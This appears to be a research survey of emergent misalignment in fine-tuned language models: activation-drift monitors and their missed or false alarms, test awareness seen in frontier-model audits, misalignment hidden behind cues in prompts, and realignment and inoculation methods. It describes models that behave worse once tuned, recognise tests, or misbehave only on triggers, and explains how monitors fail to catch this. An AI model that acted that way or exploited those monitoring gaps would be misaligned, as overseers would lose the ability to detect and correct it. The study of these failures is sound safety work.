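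The dangerous test datasets also resemble the bad medical advice used in calibration, since all three consist of plausible but harmful answers to people seeking help. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recalibrated the monitor without any advice data, using extreme-sports stories as one of the replacements. They then tested it on medical, financial and general advice. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints, more than before, but the monitor was still useful.

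With the extreme-sports data also removed, the monitor missed 68%. Llama then had only three dangerous checkpoints left for calibration, and Qwen and Gemma had none. The monitor missed every dangerous advice checkpoint in those three models. Mistral still had 65 dangerous checkpoints from the remaining datasets, and the monitor missed only 1.9% for that model. The simplest explanation is that a forest can't predict a dangerous rate without dangerous examples to average. To use this monitor, a developer first has to deliberately misalign a copy of the model, though apparently not with the same kind of data.

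### Safe and dangerous versions of the same data

The main test has no harmless dataset that changes the models much, so it can't show whether the monitor responds to harm or just to substantial training on a new subject. Nghiem and colleagues built a better comparison from the extreme-sports dataset, whose answers are first-person stories that endorse reckless behaviour. For each prompt, they had GPT-4o write another sports story that took safety seriously. They trained each model three times on 1,000 of the reckless stories and three times on the safe stories for the same prompts, and applied the monitor unchanged.

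| Model | Reckless stories: actual rate | Reckless stories: predicted rate | Safe stories: actual rate | Safe stories: predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 16.3% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% | 16.3% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% | 6.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

At the end of training, the monitor flagged 10 of the 12 models trained on reckless stories and none of the 12 trained on safe ones. The two it missed were Qwen models, whose misalignment rates were close to the threshold. Across all checkpoints in these runs, it missed 6 of the 96 dangerous ones and flagged 2 of the 216 safe ones.

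Training on safe stories also caused drift. In Llama, the drift vector had a length of about 0.41 after safe training and 0.57 after reckless training. In Gemma, it was about 0.39 after reckless training, so a harmless run on one model can cause as much drift as a harmful run on another. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on each model separately, which accounts for this difference.

This is probably the strongest result in the paper, because both sides used the same subject and prompts. The stories may still have differed in tone or length. The predictions are also a poor guide to severity, since the forest predicted little more than half of Mistral's true rate. An alarm is a reason to test the model's behaviour, and the predicted rate can't replace that test.

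### How much warning the monitor gives

Nghiem and colleagues compared the first checkpoint where the monitor raised an alarm with the first where the measured misalignment rate exceeded 6%. Across the 24 dangerous test runs, the alarm came earlier in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in 4. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, and the median was zero.

The monitor therefore detects misalignment at about the time it becomes measurable. On risky financial advice, the alarm came ten steps early on average in Llama and about three steps early in Qwen. But checkpoints were ten steps apart, and with 72 answers per checkpoint, chance could easily move the measured crossing by one checkpoint.

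The monitor may also give less advance warning because of how it is fitted. The regression links the drift at a checkpoint to the misalignment rate at that same checkpoint, so there is no particular reason to expect it to predict a later rise. Nghiem and colleagues could have tested more fairly whether internal changes come before behavioural ones by fitting it to the rate 20 or 50 steps later.

The monitor uses less computation than the behavioural test at each checkpoint. It needs one pass over 115 short prompts and no generated text, whereas the behavioural test needs 72 answers and two judgements of each. But calibrating the monitor for one model takes behavioural tests at 156 checkpoints, enough to test 12 complete runs directly. The monitor therefore saves computation overall only for someone who plans to fine-tune the same model many times.

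### Full fine-tuning, larger models and longer runs

When Nghiem and colleagues used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the unadjusted monitor missed 83 of 382 dangerous checkpoints (21.7%) and raised no false alarms. Harmful training moved the models in much the same direction under both methods, with a median cosine of 0.98 between the two methods' drift vectors, but movement along the dominant axis built up over about 60 steps with LoRA and levelled off within ten under full fine-tuning. A given distance therefore no longer corresponded to the same misalignment rate. Lowering the alarm threshold to 3.5% would have reduced the misses to 8.9%, but Nghiem and colleagues needed the test labels to find that threshold.

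A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models transferred unpredictably to two models with 14 billion parameters. On Phi-4, it caught all 49 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 68 safe ones. On Qwen 2.5 14B, it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, even though one of the smaller models belonged to the same family. Calibrating on Qwen 2.5 14B itself reduced the misses to 9.

Long runs cause the opposite problem, false alarms, because harmless drift accumulates. Nghiem and colleagues trained the four smaller models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a harmless set of instructions and answers. An alarm based only on position along the dominant axis wrongly flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Their second alarm also accounts for the number of steps, and they calibrated it with a long harmless run. It caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice, with a false-alarm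 rate of zero on three models and about 3% on Gemma.

However, that success depends on a narrow range of thresholds. The alarm goes off when the estimated probability of danger is above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, it would wrongly flag 25% of Qwen's harmless checkpoints, and with 0.6 it would miss 26% of Llama's dangerous ones.

### Starting from a misaligned model

Monitoring failed most seriously when Nghiem and colleagues changed the starting model. They merged an insecure-code adapter into Mistral 7B, which produced a misalignment rate of about 7%, and then fine-tuned the merged model on the three test datasets. The original Mistral monitor, which had worked very well on the clean model, never raised an alarm.

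This is expected, because drift is defined as zero at step 0 for every model, however badly the model behaves. Suppose a clean model has a harmlessness projection of 1.2, and insecure-code training lowers it to 0.7. If a developer starts measuring at that point, 0.7 becomes the baseline and drift excludes the earlier loss of 0.5. Further training may then make the model behave much worse while adding only a little drift.

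Recalibrating didn't solve the problem. Nghiem and colleagues extracted new directions from the misaligned model and fitted a new monitor, which flagged every checkpoint at thresholds up to 15%. To test whether it could distinguish more dangerous checkpoints from less dangerous ones, they raised the alarm threshold together with the cutoff for counting a checkpoint as dangerous. At 22%, the monitor missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, but there were only nine runs, and the uncertainty interval for misses ran from 0% to 53%. At 30%, it missed every dangerous checkpoint.

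Drift can therefore show that a disposition is changing, but not that one is already present. Anything a model acquired in pretraining or earlier post-training is part of the baseline, so this kind of monitor won't flag it. The raw projection doesn't help much, because it has no natural zero. A value of 0.7 might be a bad sign in one model and normal in another.

A developer who still has a clean earlier checkpoint could measure drift from it, which seems well worth trying. Someone who downloads a model with an unknown history has no such reference. Nghiem and colleagues recommend testing the model's behaviour before relying on the monitor, which is sensible but brings back the problem that behavioural tests miss some things.

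### Features tracked in production training runs

These experiments use small models and data chosen to cause misalignment, but in a production run, developers don't know beforehand which disposition might appear. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes what the company believes was the first internal audit of a frontier model before release. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot from post-training and compared the latents active in an early post-training snapshot with those active in the final model.

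On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, the latents whose activations fell most included one for "mystical", often harmful AI characters and another for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that post-training suppressed alternative, misaligned personas.

But latents for fake or fictional content rose on the same kind of scenario. The latent for fake or suspicious content rose more than any other on two of the test sets. On one of these, the researchers measured only the prompts, so the rise there can't have come from the model writing that it was in a test. The model seems to have come to represent the scenarios more strongly as artificial, which could also explain some of the fall in the misaligned-persona latents.

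To find out whether this affected behaviour, the researchers steered the model away from directions related to test awareness. On 100 tempting prompts, the unsteered model never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time it said it was being tested. With steering, the rate of misaligned actions was between 0% and 9%, depending on the direction. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength produced no misaligned actions. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering. In a test about financial crimes, the rate of misconduct stayed at zero with steering.

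The same steering caused considerably more misconduct in the early snapshot than in the final model. Anthropic concludes that the model's behaviour had improved for reasons other than better recognition of tests. That seems right, but the comparison uses only two snapshots, so it can't show when in post-training the improvement happened.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports a similar comparison across several checkpoints. A latent for narrative storytelling had the second-largest rise on blackmail scenarios, while latents for harmful content fell. Anthropic says the significance is unclear and suggests that the model may have increasingly treated the scenarios as stories. A latent for refusing harmful or manipulative instructions also fell on these scenarios, which would look alarming in isolation, but the card reports low rates of misconduct.

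The researchers also tracked selected latents through reinforcement learning. Those for test awareness and deception did not increase substantially. One for blunt speech did, perhaps as a side effect of training against sycophancy. Another, which promotes the words "loyal" and "faithful", rose early in post-training. The card doesn't include activation values for these changes, so outsiders can't judge their size.

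Test awareness was again more prominent by 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. This makes the choice of prompts more important when tracking traits during training. If a persona latent's activation falls on obvious tests, it may not have fallen in ordinary use. Nghiem and colleagues' neutral prompts avoid this problem, but only because they never give the model a reason to misbehave.

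Interpreting the results is also slow. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many related to syntax or particular words. The Opus 4.5 researchers manually inspected the ten latents that rose most in each comparison, and did a similar analysis of those that fell most. Such a short list could miss important latents, since the influential latent for sarcastic advice in GPT-4o ranked 89th by how much it rose.

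## Whether misalignment appears suddenly, and what changes first

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor usually raised its alarm at the same checkpoint where misalignment became measurable. A monitor can hardly give earlier warning if misalignment appears within a few training steps. If it builds up gradually, or if something else reliably changes first, a developer may have time to stop training. Researchers disagree about how suddenly misalignment appears and what changes first, partly because they measure different things at different intervals.

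### A sharp turn in a rank-1 adapter

The case for misalignment appearing suddenly comes from Turner and colleagues, who fine-tuned models with rank-1 LoRA adapters in 2025. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues found a phase transition in several model families and sizes. The adapters learned the direction for misalignment in a narrow window of training steps, and both the adapters' weights and the models' behaviour showed the change.

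A rank-1 adapter is convenient for this because its B matrix is a single vector, so researchers can follow its path through training. Rao and colleagues, who retested the claim, describe the measurement. If b(t) is the vector at step t, they compute

c(t) = cos(b(t − 5) − b(t), b(t + 5) − b(t))

When the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and c is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives 1. A spike in c therefore marks a sharp turn in the weights. To connect the turn with misalignment, researchers also have to show that behaviour changes at about the same time.

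*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), a study of DPO, uses "phase transition" for a change that meets three conditions: a summary statistic changes qualitatively over a narrow range, the outcome depends on the path taken, and different random seeds lead to different outcomes near the boundary. It reports all three in Mistral 7B as the strength of DPO varies. A sharp turn that coincides with misbehaviour would meet only the first condition.

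Results from rank-1 adapters may also not apply to ordinary fine-tuning. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* found that the shift along its persona direction in Qwen2.5-32B shrank as rank increased. But Nghiem and colleagues found that misalignment increased with rank, although the direction of drift hardly changed (cosine 0.98 between ranks 4 and 16, and 0.94 between 16 and 128). If rank affects how much misalignment develops, it could easily affect when it appears.

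### How much of the change concerns alignment

Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, looked for the transition in what the model writes. According to Truong, they broke it down into several "order parameters" described in plain English. These are quantities that distinguish the states before and after a transition. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour.

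This matters because a measure of overall change may find a transition that has little to do with misalignment. One such measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares two probability distributions P and Q with their average M:

JS = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between a model's next-token probabilities at successive checkpoints is zero when they are identical and rises with any difference. A model that suddenly began to write short, blunt answers would produce a large spike even if its advice stayed the same. Alignment accounts for 3% of the total difference, so the timing of the largest change could mostly reflect style.

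The two second-hand accounts differ on the order of events. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that alignment degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked, whereas Truong describes the order parameters as changing at the same time. Both could be roughly right if the changes overlapped, but a developer would get a warning only if alignment degraded last.

Truong also reports that behaviour changed substantially later than the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights. Some delay is unsurprising because behaviour depends on the accumulated change in the weights, which keeps growing after the gradient has peaked. Given Arnold and Lörch's result, the gradient norm could serve as an early signal that takes little compute to measure. But a peak may also occur in harmless fine-tuning, so the signal would need testing on harmless runs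 before anyone used it as an alarm.

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) compared the timing of internal and behavioural changes during low-rank fine-tuning. It tracked the overall shape of the activations in TinyLlama, Gemma and Mistral, and measured behaviour both by how often the models refused harmful prompts and by the Jensen–Shannon divergence of their outputs. The activations reorganised substantially while refusals stayed near 2–3%, but the divergence showed that the outputs had changed too. The activations changed fastest at the same time as the outputs or, in several cases, slightly earlier. Much of the apparent gap between internal and behavioural change came from using refusals, which are a coarse measure of behaviour.

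### The retest in *An Emergent Mirage*

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They also ran the opposite sequence of safe, then risky, then safe advice. They used a rank-1 adapter and, separately, rank-32 adapters throughout the model, and saved the weights every five steps. To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions.

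Misalignment rose quickly in the first round of risky training, reproducing the basic effect. The rank-1 adapter also showed a spike in c at about step 200, but c did not spike comparably when the model was realigned or misaligned again. In later rounds, c rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient norm had no clear peak apart from one near step 200 that the researchers consider spurious.

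They conclude that these internal signatures don't reliably track misalignment. The later rounds support this fairly well, but the evidence about the first spike is weaker because they compare its timing in the rank-1 model with misalignment rates from the rank-32 model. A turn in one adapter need not coincide with a behavioural change in another. A proper retest of the original claim would need both measurements from the same rank-1 run, with frequent behavioural tests around step 200.

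The paper's control for response length removed the apparent lasting protection after realignment, but it also supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. The control changed only the safe answers, so it couldn't show that the first misalignment was an artefact of length. It shows that a few examples can seem to change a model's disposition very quickly when they also change the length of its answers.

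Controlling for length also weakens the evidence for path dependence. With matched lengths, the model could go back and forth, so there is less reason to think it had crossed into a separate, stable state.

### How a steady change can look sudden

Language models turn internal scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function. With only two possible answers, one harmful and one harmless, the probability of the harmful answer is

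p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is the harmful answer's logit minus the harmless one's. Suppose that training raises z by exactly 0.2 at every step:

| Step | z | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 10 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 20 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 30 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 40 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 50 | 4 | 98.2% |

Most of the rise in harmful answers occurs between steps 20 and 40, although nothing inside this model changes abruptly. The quick change in behaviour that a user would see does not mean that the model suddenly acquired a new mechanism.

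Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found a real case of this. They trained five small models to prefer one word over a near-synonym, such as "shame" over "guilt", and saw sharp jumps in a score that combined the words' probabilities with the similarity of their embeddings (the vectors that represent them). The jumps persisted under LoRA, which left the embeddings fixed, so they couldn't have come from a sudden change in the embeddings' geometry. They traced the jumps to the softmax step. Their test used only ten sentences and no misaligned models, so it shows that this kind of illusion occurs in fine-tuning, but not that it explains Turner and colleagues' result.

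Researchers' choices can make the curve look even steeper. A test with 72 answers at step 10 would find no harmful ones about 27% of the time, and the model would then look unchanged. With checkpoints only at steps 0 and 50, the rate of harmful answers would appear to jump from 0.2% to 98.2%. An alarm set at 6% would go off after step 16, but this seemingly precise onset depends entirely on the choice of 6%.

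As in OpenAI's data-mixture experiment, the judge's cut-off can hide the early part of a gradual decline. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeated its main comparison with cut-offs from 50 to 90. The misalignment rates changed, but the difference between models before and after fine-tuning remained. This supports the finding that misalignment occurs, but the step at which the rate first becomes noticeable can still depend on the cut-off. A single rate can also miss the beginning of a change. Domingues and colleagues found that low overall rates can conceal substantial shifts in individual behaviours.

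The wording of the test has a similar effect. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that lengthening the evaluation prompts substantially shifted measured misalignment in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Much of the disagreement about whether mixing in benign data prevents misalignment came from the evaluation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that even paraphrasing the prompt or adding a random token to the end could influence the behaviour. If a different prompt raised z by 1 throughout the example above, the 6% alarm would come five steps earlier with no change in training.

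### Early stopping

Stopping training early helps only if the model learns enough of the intended task before misalignment appears. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* by training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on secure or insecure code, with five random seeds for each, and evaluating checkpoints every ten steps. They sampled answers and also measured the log-probability of misaligned choices, which can reveal a change before any sampled answer is misaligned.

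Log-probabilities changed rapidly at first in both the secure and the insecure models, and the two groups separated only after about 40 steps. From then on, the probability of misaligned choices rose steadily in the insecure models and levelled off or fell in the secure ones. Without the secure models for comparison, the first 40 steps could easily have looked like the onset of misalignment. Nadaf's forecast from the first training step predicts which questions will shift but not when misalignment will set in.

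Performance on the coding task diverged before step 40 and kept improving afterwards, so Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping would be a simple remedy. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* presents early stopping as much more promising. It fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, for each run that became misaligned, looked for the last checkpoint whose alignment did not differ statistically significantly from that of a model trained on secure code.

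| Model and run | Last safe step (of 40) | Coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B base | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base | 36 | 98.5% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the clearest example, because stopping at step 8 instead of step 40 kept nearly all of the skill and avoided measurable misalignment. But Qwen3-235B's safe period ended at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a developer couldn't rely on an earlier run to choose the stopping point. The exact steps are slightly uncertain, since the paper describes checkpoints five steps apart but lists mostly multiples of four.

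Training steps also aren't comparable across papers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* used 128 examples per step, while Rao and colleagues used eight, so step 8 in the former corresponds to about step 128 in the latter.

The two sides agree that the coding skill starts to appear before broad misalignment. They disagree about whether the model has learned enough of the skill by then to make stopping training worthwhile. Model size and the choice of coding test may explain some of this disagreement. Measurement may also exaggerate the delay. A coding score can reach its ceiling while the model is still fitting the data more closely, and a difference in alignment counts only once it is large enough to be significant. One continuous process could therefore look like two stages. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased logarithmically as the training loss fell, which fits a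 continuous process at least as well as a separate late stage.

Misalignment is much harder to avoid when models are trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 models trained on it in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* became misaligned, on average at 38.6% progress, and none could avoid this while keeping at least 90% of task performance. The harmful advice overlaps with what the alignment test measures, so a checkpoint that has learned the task tends to fail the test.

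Early stopping may also leave a model easier to misalign than it appears. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as its counterpart trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the version fully trained on insecure code. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate checkpoints weren't available, the study cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. A developer who tries either remedy should test the chosen model with adversarial prompts as well as standard ones.

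### Hallucination before malice

If one kind of bad behaviour consistently came before another, it could serve as a warning even without access to the model's activations. In the ICLR workshop paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) looked for such an order in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the model on normal, mildly wrong and strongly wrong versions of medical and mathematical data. Every two training steps, GPT-4.1-mini scored the model's answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination and evil. They averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, instead of applying a cut-off, which makes their curves less prone to artificial jumps.

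In the medical runs with wrong data, the hallucination score rose from step 2 and peaked at about 95. The evil score began to rise at steps 14–16, and by step 20 it had reached 31 with mildly wrong data and 47 with strongly wrong data. Models trained on correct data stayed near zero. Park and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that making things up is easier to learn because models already pick up the habit in pretraining, while malice requires overcoming safety training.

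The reported lead of 18–22 checkpoints would be 36–44 steps. That can't be the gap between the reported onsets, which are only 12–14 steps apart, or six or seven checkpoints. The shorter gap could still be useful to someone who tests continuously, but it leaves much less time to react.

In mathematics, the hallucination score rose above 60 while the evil score stayed below 0.75. A warning based on the hallucination score would have triggered in both subjects, but malice followed only in medicine. Park and colleagues attribute the contrast to the formal nature of mathematics. That can't be a general explanation, because training on wrong mathematical answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned in OpenAI's experiments and Qwen3.6-27B in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' study. The contrast may be specific to Park and colleagues' model, its size or their datasets.

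*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also gives reason to doubt that untruthfulness usually appears first. Five of its insecure-code runs lost both alignment and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Alignment failed first in three runs, accuracy failed first in one, and both failed after the same checkpoint in the fifth. With medical training, misalignment again appeared well before TruthfulQA accuracy declined.

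The two studies may not conflict, because inventing facts and repeating misconceptions are different failures. Training on wrong medical answers also directly teaches a model something close to what Park and colleagues' hallucination score measures. Their result may mean that the model first learns the task and then generalises to malice, with hallucination as a sign of the first stage. If so, the best warning sign would differ between datasets, and a developer would have to know what the model was learning from the data to choose the right sign.

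### Why sensitivity to dose is not early warning

An exploratory forum study fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on medical advice of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% was bad. It measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between each model's layer-12 activations and those of a model trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, the distance was 28% as large as with 100% bad advice, and with 10% it was 45% as large. But judges flagged a meaningful share of answers to the original questions only when all the advice was bad. With more revealing questions found by an automated search, they flagged a meaningful share starting at 50% bad advice.

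This resembles OpenAI's finding that latent #10 in GPT-4o rose clearly at 5% bad data, well before misalignment appeared on the standard test. The forum result is harder to interpret, because cosine distance measures how far activations have moved but not whether they have moved toward misalignment. For small angles,

1 − cos θ ≈ θ²/2

so 28% of the distance corresponds to about 53% of the angle. It would be surprising if 5% of the bad data caused more than half of the harmful change. Two models trained on the same good advice with different random seeds would also differ somewhat, and the size of that difference would show how much of the 28% is noise.

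As with OpenAI's mixtures, each dose of bad data produced a separate finished model. The model with 5% bad data may never become misaligned, however long a developer waits.

Suppose an internal measure detects a harmful change once it reaches 5% of its full size, and a behavioural test detects it at 50%. If the change at the end of training is proportional to the share of bad data, the internal measure can detect it with a tenth of the share that the behavioural test needs. But this sensitivity doesn't guarantee an earlier warning during training. If a run on entirely bad data completes the change in ten steps, and the developer saves a checkpoint every ten steps, both measures will detect it at the first checkpoint, when it is already complete. If the same change took 1,000 steps, the internal measure would detect it at step 50, 450 steps before the behavioural test.

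*Subliminal Corruption* (2025) trained student models on different numbers of poisoned examples and found that sycophancy jumped at around 250 examples, then stayed fairly stable at higher numbers. This comparison between models doesn't show whether sycophancy rose suddenly or gradually within a training run.

Researchers could test directly how much earlier internal measures detect misalignment than behavioral tests do by applying both to the same training runs, with several doses of harmful data and closely spaced checkpoints. They would first need to set the detection thresholds so that both methods have the same false-positive rate on harmless fine-tuning. Otherwise, an internal measure could seem to give earlier warning only because its threshold was lower.

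## Whether the misaligned disposition is stable and can be removed

Developers can try to remove misalignment with further training. In GPT-4o this took little more than a hundred good examples, so the disposition was probably not very stable in that model. In other experiments, though, retrained models that passed the usual test questions still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad training data. It is also unclear whether misaligned models have one consistent character to remove.

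### Realignment on benign data

Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then fine-tuned it again, in batches of four examples, on either secure code or correct health advice.

| Retraining data | Start | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 30 | Step 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 17.7% | 15.0% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Correct health advice | 17.7% | 12.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

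The remaining 0.1% misalignment came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on good health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, so aligned behavior generalizes across subjects much as misaligned behavior did.

Recovery was less complete on a broader set of tests. Every kind of misconduct became rarer, but some kinds were still above baseline after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues note that the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code, the original trained behaviour, more often than the model retrained on secure code. They suggest that data from another subject mainly suppresses the broad misalignment and leaves more of the narrow behaviour in place.

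Similarly, the toxic persona latent's activation fell during retraining on health advice, but not to its original level, even though only 0.5% of answers were still misaligned. The excess activation could be a remnant of the persona or a harmless side effect of the code training. Steering the realigned model and the original with this latent, and comparing how easily each becomes misaligned, would help distinguish these explanations.

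This was also a mild case, since bad advice had produced misalignment rates of 56% or more in the same model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) covers more combinations, with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct misaligned in 12 ways and each resulting model retrained on 12 kinds of aligned data. Misalignment was low in most cases after retraining, whether or not the aligned data resembled the data that had caused the misalignment. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3-7B.

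A harsher test found more misalignment left after retraining. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers, then on correct answers to the same questions. They sampled ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts and kept only the most harmful answer to each. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after training on the wrong answers and fell only to 0.43 after training on the correct ones. When the harmful training data was insecure code instead, it rose to 0.39 and fell to 0.24.

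Much of the contrast with GPT-4o probably comes from scoring the worst of ten answers. If a model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, at least one of ten answers will be harmful 65% of the time. Model size also mattered, since the full GPT-4.1 went from 0.80 to 0.18 after correct trivia, while the two smaller versions must have stayed at about 0.55 on average. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) also reports a partial recovery in an agent that works with images, whose misalignment score fell from 70.7 to 40.8 after one round of benign fine-tuning.

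Weckauff and colleagues found that retraining can reduce misalignment without examples of good advice. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B models that had been misaligned by medical, financial or sports advice on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious. Harmful answers became less common, and 600 examples in which it denies being conscious had a comparable effect. One possible explanation is that both datasets present the speaker as an AI reflecting on its own nature, which could strengthen the default Assistant, much as restoring the assistant latent did in GPT-4o. But a third dataset, in which the assistant claims to be self-aware, did not have the same effect, which this explanation doesn't obviously account for.

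Blocking the persona's features during training on bad data does not permanently prevent misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) discouraged a model from using a chosen set of sparse autoencoder latents during this training. This worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with longer training, even when the researchers froze every layer after the blocked one. They conclude that the model could use other directions in the same layer. A monitor that read only the blocked latents would probably have missed the returning misalignment.

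### Misalignment behind a cue

Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for broad misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a cue from the bad training data. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed the standard question about being bored on a road trip to ask about a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were misaligned.

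They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. Here the cue was a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string. In a separate experiment, they trained on insecure code first and then on chat, as a developer trying to repair a model would.

Rates close to zero are hard to compare, so the table also gives the effect of the cue in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the misalignment rate. The log-odds are the quantity z from the earlier softmax example.

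| Training of GPT-4o | Rate without cue | Rate with cue | Effect of cue in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% | 2.0 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | At least 4.3 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | At least 4.4 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | About 0.04% | 0.41% | 2.3 |

The last column is only a rough guide because the first row comes from Betley and colleagues' earlier experiment, each rate averages results across very different questions, and 0.04% corresponds to about one answer.

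Still, mixing in chat examples and training on them afterwards seem to work differently. In a mixture, bad answers occur only in coding requests, and the chat examples penalise bad behaviour everywhere else. The model can fit both by linking bad behaviour to the coding format, which then affects its behaviour far more than it did after training on insecure code alone. Later chat training contains nothing to weaken or strengthen that link. It lowers the general tendency to behave badly so far that the coding format can bring little of it back.

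This might also explain why dilution looked less effective in OpenAI's experiments, where the good and bad examples were both code or both health advice. The model couldn't use format to tell them apart, so the misalignment showed up on ordinary questions.

Later benign training works much better here than the phrase "conditional misalignment" might suggest. The 0.41% is roughly ten answers out of 2,400, mostly from two of the eight questions. Dilution works much worse. When only a fifth of GPT-4.1's data was insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time with the cue and at most 2.1% of the time without the cue.

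Misalignment from reinforcement learning is a more worrying case of persistence. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave safety training to models that had become misaligned by learning to cheat on coding tasks. The misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. The safety training used chat-like prompts, so it may not have covered the situations in which the models had learned to misbehave.

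This is hard to test for without knowing what the bad data looked like. Hardly anyone would think to ask about the sea unless they knew about the fish recipes.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting tries to prevent the general shift. The developer gives every bad training example a system prompt that explains the bad behaviour, for instance by requesting it, and leaves that prompt out when the model is in use.

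Under the persona selection model, bad behaviour that a prompt requests is little evidence of a bad character, which suggests why this could work. Nadaf found some support for this in Qwen2.5-14B, where a prompt requesting the bad behaviour reduced the first training step's push towards misaligned answers. A scrambled prompt of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. Nadaf did not finish training these models, so the result doesn't show how they would have behaved afterwards.

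Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code under the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved well on the standard questions with no system prompt. But telling them they were a "maximally truth-seeking AI" brought the misalignment back, and under some system prompts the misalignment rate reached 31%. The same harmless prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. The harmless prompts resembled the inoculation prompt mainly in form, as short statements about what the assistant is like, and many real system prompts begin with such a statement.

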